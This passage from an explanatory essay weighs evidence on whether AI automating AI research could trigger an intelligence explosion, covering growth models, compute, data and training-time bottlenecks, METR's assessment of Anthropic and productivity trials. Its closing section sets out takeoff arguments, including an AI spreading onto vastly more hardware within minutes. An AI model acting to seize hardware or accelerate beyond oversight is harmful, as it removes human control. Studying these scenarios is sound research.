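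The figure is based on the model by Cunningham and colleagues. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published the essay, lists Naam's main reasons in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). First, OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Second, each increase in capability produces a smaller speed-up than the one before. Third, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Fourth, there was no sign in September that progress was accelerating.

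The data on automation describe present models and will change as models improve. Diminishing returns would remain even after full automation, so they are the more serious obstacle. Smith also cites work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. An explosion could still happen under that condition. In the 17-month example, where β is 1.01, ideas also get harder to find, but progress accelerates because labour grows even faster.

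The model's inputs are also uncertain. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the model's nine authors call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least sure how much more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Because the model multiplies its links together, an error in that link changes the result proportionally. If the link were five times stronger than assumed, a loop estimated at 0.2 would be at the threshold of 1. The two authors say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

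Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. Naam emphasises the shortfall, while Chan and colleagues cite the same paper and write that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Both can be right if the loop is strengthening quickly. If its strength doubled every year, a fivefold shortfall would last a little over two years and a tenfold one a little over three.

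Naam's point that progress was not accelerating is the weakest of the four, for a theoretical reason and an empirical one. The theoretical reason comes from Burtsev's model, in which a loop can pass the threshold well before anyone notices. An extra gain multiplies by at most the reproduction number on each trip around the loop, so if that number is 1.1 and each trip takes three months, the gain would need almost two years to double. Burtsev also shows that studying a single company may miss a self-amplifying loop. If each of two companies recovers 0.7 of every gain in its own later research and passes another 0.4 to its rival, neither has a self-amplifying loop alone, but together they have one with a reproduction number of 1.1.

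The empirical reason is that METR, in its November assessment of Anthropic, found that progress there had accelerated and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues that AI must have sped up research work by far more than the measured doubling of progress, because research labour is only one input to progress and its returns diminish steeply.

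This argument implies that AI is more useful today, but also that an explosion is harder. If AI had quadrupled effective labour and progress had only doubled, λ would be 0.5, and the loop could accelerate after full automation only if β were below 0.5. By contrast, with the λ of 1.40 from the 17-month example, 64% more labour would have doubled the pace of progress. Someone who accepts Linch's reading should therefore be suspicious of the 17-month figure.

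The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel bases a different reply on where the technology is heading. In an essay from November that Smith quotes, Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics and competitive programming, where models went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years through thousands of rounds of automatically checked practice. He adds that today's models already work at about ten times human speed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

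If Patel is right, AI's share of the research will rise quickly and figures based on today's share will soon be out of date. That would answer the part of Naam's case that rests on OpenAI's data, but not the part about diminishing returns, which a fully automated workforce would also face. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would overcome diminishing returns and bring dramatic gains.

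Some of the disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR's note says that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that runs without people. Linch writes that recursive self-improvement is already in its early-to-middle stages. Naam agrees that AI is helping to improve itself, and disputes only that the loop can sustain itself.

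Better data could reduce the remaining uncertainty. Chan and colleagues say that a good estimate of $r$ requires figures on how companies divide their research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running automated researchers. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report these figures. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times too, especially for the first stage of training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

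## What could slow the loop

The growth equation describes a company limited only by research labour. A real company also needs data and time to train each new model, computers to test its researchers' ideas, and people for any work that AI can't do. A shortage of any of these could slow progress even if $r$ is well above 1.

### Experiments

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and 100 computers, and testing an idea takes one researcher and one computer for a week. The company tests 100 ideas a week. If automation gives it 10,000 researchers but no more computers, it still tests 100 ideas a week, and 9,900 researchers have to wait. Here, researchers and computers are complements. But perhaps the extra researchers can work out which ideas will fail without testing them, and save the computers for the promising ones. If more thinking can always replace more testing, researchers and computers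 are substitutes, and extra researchers keep speeding up progress.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If computing gets 1% cheaper relative to wages and the company responds by using 2% more computing per researcher, σ is 2. Values above 1 mean substitutes and values below 1 mean complements. In the standard formula, with equal weights on compute $K$ and labour $L$, research effort is

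$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

If both inputs start at 1 and labour increases 100-fold, effort rises about 30-fold when σ is 2, but less than twofold when σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, effort can never more than double, however many researchers the company adds.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out how the feedback loop depends on σ. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates under the usual condition that $r$ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is stricter. With equal weights, $r$ would have to exceed 2, more than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of compute caps research effort, and progress accelerates only if discoveries get easier as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible,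 because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

The estimates of σ, which measures how easily compute and labour substitute for each other, use data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. They are based on how research compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Counting raw compute gives a σ of 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes. Counting the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and labour almost perfect complements.

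The answer reverses because raw compute was getting cheaper while large experiments were getting more expensive. If the price of computing halves but the largest training run needs four times as much of it, an experiment on that scale costs twice as much. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If the relevant price is that of raw compute, they were using compute to replace something else, but if it is that of large experiments, they probably couldn't do without those experiments.

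Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, because the method uses only changes over time. But Whitfill and Wu warn that if the ratio changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89, which is in the range for complements, when they calculate chip prices differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

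How much the loop slows depends largely on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues find that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but that other results may not carry over. A company that can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. But this raises the limit on the number of experiments only once. To keep accelerating, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, or find improvements that need no experiments. More efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for the experiments and the main training run in the same proportion.

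The company could also buy more chips, though this takes time. Epoch AI guesses that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time. By Epoch's figures, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 if it kept growing at its current rate, but longer lead times would push that back to about 2035. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition got at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

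A fixed stock of chips might limit training as well as experiments. Some algorithmic improvements only help in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability is $\min(A,T)\times T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Once $A$ passes $T$, further discoveries add nothing until the company has more compute. Real algorithms are surely less extreme, but the more closely they follow this formula, the less a software-only loop can achieve.

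### Data

Language models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote, and people don't write new text as fast as developers use it. The newsletter *AI Forecasting* reports an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Experts can write examples for models to learn from, but they may struggle to demonstrate work that is beyond any human.

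Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic and argues that growth in training data can stay on trend until 2030. As human text runs short, this growth would require other sources, and the main candidate is synthetic data, which models generate. A model that trains on its own unchecked answers mostly learns to repeat its mistakes. But if something can pick out the correct answers, the selection adds information the model didn't have.

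The method works so well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the results. If a check takes one second, a single machine can do 86,400 of them in a day. A biologist who wants to know whether a compound kills a tumour has to grow cells, dose them and wait. If that takes a week, one laboratory bench produces 52 results a year, some of them misleading, and a compound that works in a dish may still not help patients. A model can propose new compounds as quickly as new programs, but testing the compounds takes far longer.

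AI research, like programming, gives relatively quick feedback. Chan and colleagues note that agents can change a training method, observe the result and identify which changes speed up their own progress. The loop might therefore continue despite a shortage of data, while models improved much more slowly in biology and other fields where feedback is slow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to improve algorithms could discover one that learns from far fewer examples, which would ease the shortage in every field and might close the gap.

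Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and another that most of it lets models get more out of the same data. If the first argument is right, a company can't count on better algorithms to make up for missing data. But some kinds of data are easier to expand than others. Filtering web text better is probably a one-time gain, whereas AI can help build new training environments for as long as there are checkable tasks to put in them.

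### Training time

A company must wait for a training run to finish, however many researchers it has. The longest runs now take three months or more. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, a length that current trends would reach in about 2027, because longer runs stop making economic sense. A company in the middle of a very long run can't take full advantage of better chips and methods that appear after it starts, and a rival that starts later may overtake it.

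During an intelligence explosion, methods would go out of date faster, which would favour much shorter training runs. More efficient training makes shorter runs possible, but the more a company shortens a run, the less it improves the model. Suppose training becomes eight times as efficient. The company could then match its last model in about 11 days instead of 90, or train for the full 90 days and get eight times the effective compute. It could also choose something in between, such as a 30-day run with a little under three times the effective compute.

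Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow an explosion without preventing it. In its spreadsheet model, the explosion takes about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Except under very extreme assumptions, the explosion takes more than ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second. Forethought describes this as a rough research note and has limited confidence in its methods.

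Developers can avoid waiting for a new model to be trained by repeatedly post-training the one they have, but it is unknown how far this can improve it. If most of a model's ability depends on its long first stage of training, further gains from post-training will presumably become harder to achieve.

Training runs are only the most visible example of work that has to happen in sequence. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory that adds engineers to raise its productivity. However many it adds, productivity won't double in the next ten minutes, because the engineers have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they can build on it. Training runs and experiments likewise contain computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments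 at once, but only something like faster chips would make each one finish sooner.

The need for coordination could also slow the loop, since a million automated researchers are useful only if they pursue different plans and learn from one another's results. They have some advantages over people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. But copies of today's models also share the same biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein.

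Trammell therefore adds a quantity to the growth model, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results. If this technology improves as fast as the automated workforce grows, the model's predictions stay the same. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the software improves, the explosion happens later. If it improves more slowly still, just fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. Hardly anyone has studied which of these cases is realistic. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time to find out when additional agents stop helping.

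### Tasks that resist automation

Imagine a research project that takes 100 hours of work, of which AI can do 90 and people have to do 10. If AI does its part ten times as fast as people did, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 hours, and the speed-up is 5.3-fold. If AI does its part instantly, the project still takes 10 hours, so the speed-up can never exceed tenfold. In general, if people keep a share $h$ of the work and AI does the rest $s$ times as fast,

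$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s},$$

which approaches $1/h$ as $s$ grows.

| How much faster AI does its part | Speed-up with 10% left to people | Speed-up with 1% left to people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 91 |
| Instantly | 10 | 100 |

Once AI is very fast, progress depends much more on automating more of the remaining work than on making AI faster, which hardly helps. The software can have the same bottleneck. If two steps of training use equal compute and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that step's compute to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the component that is easy to improve is no longer the one that matters.

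In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that recent gains are concentrated in tasks that a computer can check, and that they don't show models improving in the other ways that research requires. He describes a study from this summer in which agents were given the research questions of unpublished conference papers and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could build the software for their experiments, but they made poor use of feedback and didn't change course when an approach had clearly failed. Newer models may do better. But if people still have to decide when to abandon an approach, that could take far more than 10% of the time on a project that AI has otherwise made fast.

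The tenfold cap also assumes that the share left to people stays at 10%. If that share halves every year, the cap doubles every year. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility in a model of the wider economy, where progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in the model as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research elsewhere leads to a mathematical singularity within six years.

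The finding depends mostly on automation being "fast enough", but doesn't establish that it will be. Chan and colleagues point out that there are no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much those tasks would hold back the rest. The simulation also draws on the whole economy, so it is weaker evidence for an explosion in software alone.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tests the software-only case against data. In this model AI never automates all of AI research, yet progress can still explode. That takes two things at once. AI must keep taking over more of the remaining tasks, and it must keep getting cheaper to run, because otherwise the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. The model also relaxes an assumption in the 100-hour example, which treats every task as indispensable in a fixed amount. Tadepalli lets plentiful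 work on some tasks partly make up for scarce work on others, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. With 10% of tasks left to people, the cap on research effort is then not 10 times but about

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.1}\right)^{1/(1-0.61)} \approx 370 \text{ times}.$$

Tadepalli estimates a return to research effort for each of the two requirements, and both returns must exceed 1 for an explosion. Based on the growth in METR's time horizon, the return for taking over new tasks is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). The return for getting cheaper to run is only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, and in 80% of them efficiency is the tighter constraint. These estimates suggest that hard-to-automate tasks are the smaller obstacle. But the time horizon comes from software and research tasks with a measured completion time. If the last tasks to resist automation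 are matters of judgement, the time horizon may overstate how quickly AI will take them over. The model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training.

### Which limits would stop the loop

A lasting shortage of experiments or a share of human work that never shrinks would stop the acceleration. Either would cap research effort while discoveries kept getting harder, so growth would eventually slow. There could still be a considerable burst of progress first. Suppose automation raised research effort tenfold overnight and then no further, with λ and β both equal to 1 and software previously doubling every 4.5 months. Progress would start at ten times its old pace and fall back to that pace once the software was ten times better. By then, the company would have made about 15 months of ordinary progress in just under six months.

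Long training runs would only delay the intelligence explosion, unless Trammell's least favourable case holds, in which sequential work keeps growth at a steady exponential rate. They also set a minimum time between model generations, which rules out growth to infinity in a finite time but not very fast progress. A shortage of data is more likely to make the explosion uneven than to stop it, because AI research can produce much of its own feedback. The exception is choosing what to research, which gives models little feedback. If training on checkable tasks doesn't teach them to make that choice, people will still have to make it.

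If a fixed stock of chips does limit experiments, a company can raise that limit by buying or building more hardware. But the loop would then run at the speed of data centre construction and chip production, over years rather than months.

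## How much AI research has sped up so far

If those limits were already holding progress back, AI companies would be adding agents without improving their models any faster. The best evidence that progress has accelerated comes from one company, Anthropic, and most of it is secret. Published speed-up figures range from 1.1x to 12x, largely because some measure how fast models improve, while others measure how much work researchers get done or how quickly people finish one particular task.

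### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's assessment, published on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees working inside Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

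The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that this number has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace.

That interval reflects the noise in one method of analysing the scores. Other reasonable methods METR tried gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, a year brings about 13 months of progress at the old pace, which hardly anyone would notice, while at 2.9 it brings almost three years. Including models from all developers gives a lower estimate of 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic understated its earlier scores, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or because its models are less tuned to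 benchmarks than those of other companies.

METR's overall conclusion, based partly on evidence it could not publish, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, Chan and Huamani (2026) mention some disagreement within the METR team.

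METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, although other factors probably contributed when progress first picked up in late 2025. This puts the progress multiplier, which compares progress with AI help to progress without it, somewhat below 2. If progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old pace, and the multiplier is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Starting from the 1.4 estimate instead, it is about 1.3. (Both figures ignore whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025.)

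Humans still do the most important work in AI research. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it could.

### What outsiders can't check

The 80% guess matters most for the feedback loop, but it is the hardest for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Anthropic also redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is directly relevant to whether experiments or data are slowing the loop, but the analysis behind it is also missing. METR said much of the redacted evidence had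 several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not resolve these questions.

Publicly released models give weaker evidence of a speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone looking only at these models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Mowshowitz thinks recent internal models make that argument untenable, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The result still surprised some specialists, including the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

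Anthropic's public statements understated the speed-up, even though the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and investors like fast progress. The sale came two weeks after the assessment appeared. In August, Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

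Anthropic also had a reason to report a figure below 2, because its safety policy ties a warning threshold to a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold. Because Anthropic had incentives in both directions, the share sale is weak evidence of whether the figure is too high or too low, but it is a stronger reason to want the missing evidence.

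METR disclosed its own conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

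### From faster progress to faster researchers

As Linch argues, doubling progress may require much more than doubling research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, tries to estimate how much more. The estimate has three steps.

The first step separates algorithms from hardware. Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If the total has doubled while training compute grows as before, then

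$$\underbrace{0.5}_{\text{compute}} + \underbrace{1.5}_{\text{algorithms}} = 2,$$

so algorithms now improve three times as fast as they did. If they used to supply two-thirds of the growth, they only need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's own estimate is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step separates labour from experiments. Cotra assumes that labour $L$ and experimental compute $K$ matter equally:

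$$\text{speed of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{L \times K}.$$

If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up. Making algorithms improve twice as fast takes $2^2 = 4$ times the labour, and making them improve three times as fast takes $3^2 = 9$ times, which gives the estimate of four to nine times.

The third step accounts for discoveries getting harder to make. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute offset this and kept progress steady. At the new pace, researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner, but the human workforce grows about as fast as before. AI therefore has to help more and more to keep progress at double its old speed. Cotra estimates that after several months, labour would need to be sped up perhaps tenfold, but says a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible.

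We can use the growth equation to roughly estimate the size of this last adjustment. Suppose algorithms used to improve threefold a year and have improved 2.5 times as fast for the past six months. They are now about 2.3 times better than they would have been at the old pace. With $r$ at 1.39, as in the 17-month example, keeping up the new pace takes $2.3^{1/1.39} \approx 1.8$ times as much labour as it did at the start. The new pace initially required $2.5^2$, or 6.25, times the old labour, so it now requires about 11 times.

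Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, doing everything ten times faster. She warns against picturing it as a team of ten for every researcher, since ten people get less than ten times as much valuable work done per hour. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

The weakest link is the square root. It sets λ, the exponent on labour, to 0.5, and the answer changes a great deal with other values:

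| λ | Labour needed for algorithms to improve twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |

No one has measured λ well at AI companies, so the four-to-nine range is much less certain than the doubling it is based on, which is itself uncertain. If overall progress were only 1.4 times as fast, and algorithms had supplied half of the earlier growth, they would now have to improve 1.8 times as fast. That would take a little over three times the labour at the start.

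Still, if Cotra's first step is right, it is evidence against one of the limits on the loop, the scarcity of compute for experiments. When experiments and researchers are strong complements, with σ at 0.5 and equal weights, extra labour alone can at most double research effort. Algorithms could not then improve 2.5 times as fast without more compute for experiments. So if they did, either Anthropic increased that compute unusually fast, or better-chosen experiments partly make up for scarce compute.

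Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the work also gets harder, as the third step describes, and the arithmetic doesn't show that AI's contribution will grow faster than the difficulty.

### What researchers say and what trials find

Cotra supports her estimate of a tenfold speedup with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say the company's internal models speed them up about 12-fold. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people have badly misjudged how much AI speeds them up before.

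In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source software developers. According to a summary reproduced by 3Blue1Brown, the developers expected AI tools to cut their task times by 24%, and outside experts predicted a cut of 38 to 39%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Those tools are far behind today's, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, though people's impressions of how much AI speeds up their work may well still differ from measurements.

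METR (2026) raised the same problem when it reviewed an Anthropic staff survey this spring. It criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. The company was using the survey to argue that automation was limited, so unreliable surveys can mislead in either direction.

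Controlled trials are a better method, but they have become hard to run. METR started a second one in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI were presumably among the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

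Researchers can get around the refusals by giving everyone AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

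The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI. For Fable 5 to make people ten times as fast on this task, matching Cotra's figure, Opus 4.6 would already need to have made them about 5.5 times as fast. That is conceivable for a task with a clear score, which an agent can work on by itself, but harder to believe for research as a whole. Anthropic's staff also have stronger internal models, so the pilot doesn't rule out Cotra's figure.

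### The companies' own figures

Companies have better data on how much work AI has automated than on how much it has sped up research. By May 2026, AI was writing over 80% of Anthropic's approved code. A more informative figure, which Chan and colleagues also cite, is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. At Anthropic, that share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

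Handing 26% of the work to AI would not by itself explain a large speed-up. If that work now took people no time and they did the rest at their old pace, they would finish in 74% of the time, a speed-up of 1.35 times. To reach Cotra's tenfold speed-up, AI would also have to make people 7.4 times as fast at the remaining 74%. Most of the gain would therefore have to come from AI helping people rather than replacing them.

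The trend is more striking than the level, though it covers only five months. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly gets close to full automation by the end of that year. A share can grow 26-fold from 1%, but a share of 26% would reach 100% before it quadrupled. The easiest work to hand over also presumably went first.

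In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers now contribute code faster and run more experiments, but the company expects overall progress to increase less than code contributions and experiments have, because research has many potential bottlenecks. It says only that the data fit a widespread impression among its staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

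That caution is sensible, because an agent can double the number of experiments by running unnecessary ones. In November OpenAI published a broader set of measurements, including lines of code, experiments, spending on agents relative to labour costs, and its own version of the Epoch index. Only the index measures whether the models get better. Google has disclosed less. Chan and colleagues quote it as saying its staff use AI "to different degrees" in almost all coding, technical design and research ideation.

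### Longer tasks, and less tidy ones

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, provides a check that doesn't depend on any company's internal data. In 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the previous version of METR's plot. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 a year at the first rate and 8 at the second.

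In the 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Steady exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so this shows that progress remains rapid, but not that it is still speeding up.

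Models still lag on some of the new tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models were weak on open-ended work. In a summary that Anthropic had the chance to review and edit, METR (2026) similarly judged the newest Claude, Mythos 5.2, to be a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

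Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can grade, which are also the easiest to train on. Epoch AI found that AI progress has accelerated mainly on measures of programming and mathematics. It found no similar acceleration on a test of unusual machine-learning problems that recent training had not targeted, although the data were too sparse to rule it out.

Performance on ordinary work lags further behind. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a 27-hour horizon extrapolated from benchmarks with company data on real research tasks, which imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

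So the doubling at Anthropic may be real but largely confined to work that a computer can check. That would still speed up a good deal of AI research, which includes plenty of such work. It would help much less with choosing what to research, where METR's staff could not use any of the models' proposals.

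## Whether the jump would be sudden

Even if Anthropic were improving its models twice as fast as before, progress could still be smooth. The best-known arguments that it will jump suddenly come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has defended them in two long debates. He debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, in blog posts collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, and Paul Christiano in 2021, in an online discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

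### How the trend could break

In both debates Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. Let $k$ be the average number of new splits that each split causes. Two reactors with almost the same design could have a $k$ of 0.999 and 1.001. The reaction would die out in the first and grow about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations in the second. Yudkowsky uses the example to argue against the claim that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come well before AI that is great at it.

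The analogy leaves out generation time, which is a small fraction of a second in a reactor. If each generation of AI takes three months, a quantity with a $k$ of 1.001 needs about 173 years to double. Crossing the threshold would cause a sudden jump only if AI went well past it at once, or if generations became much shorter.

Yudkowsky argues that a single missing insight might carry AI well past human level. His main evidence is human evolution. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Evolution selected our ancestors for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the same kind of brain could later design nuclear plants. Since evolution adds only a few genes at a time, Yudkowsky infers that a small change in design can open up many fields at once. In 2008 he expected the main jump to come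 when an AI learned to do "AI theory", meaning that it could rewrite the textbook on artificial intelligence as well as its own code.

Spare hardware could make such a change much larger. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* describes a "hardware overhang", in which the world has enough chips to run many powerful AI systems before anyone has written the software. Yudkowsky points out that the brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold over five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. He allows that 10,000 times the computing power might make the AI only ten times better at improving itself, but this could still take it over the threshold.

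The hardware argument is weaker now than in 2008, because AI companies already keep enormous numbers of chips busy with the best software they have. A better training method would also need a training run before it produced a better model. But a deliberate pause could bring the overhang back. Christiano thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people can't or won't use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day start. CeSIA's chapter says chipmakers would probably make fewer chips during a long pause if data centres stopped buying them, which would partly limit the overhang.

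### Why progress might stay continuous

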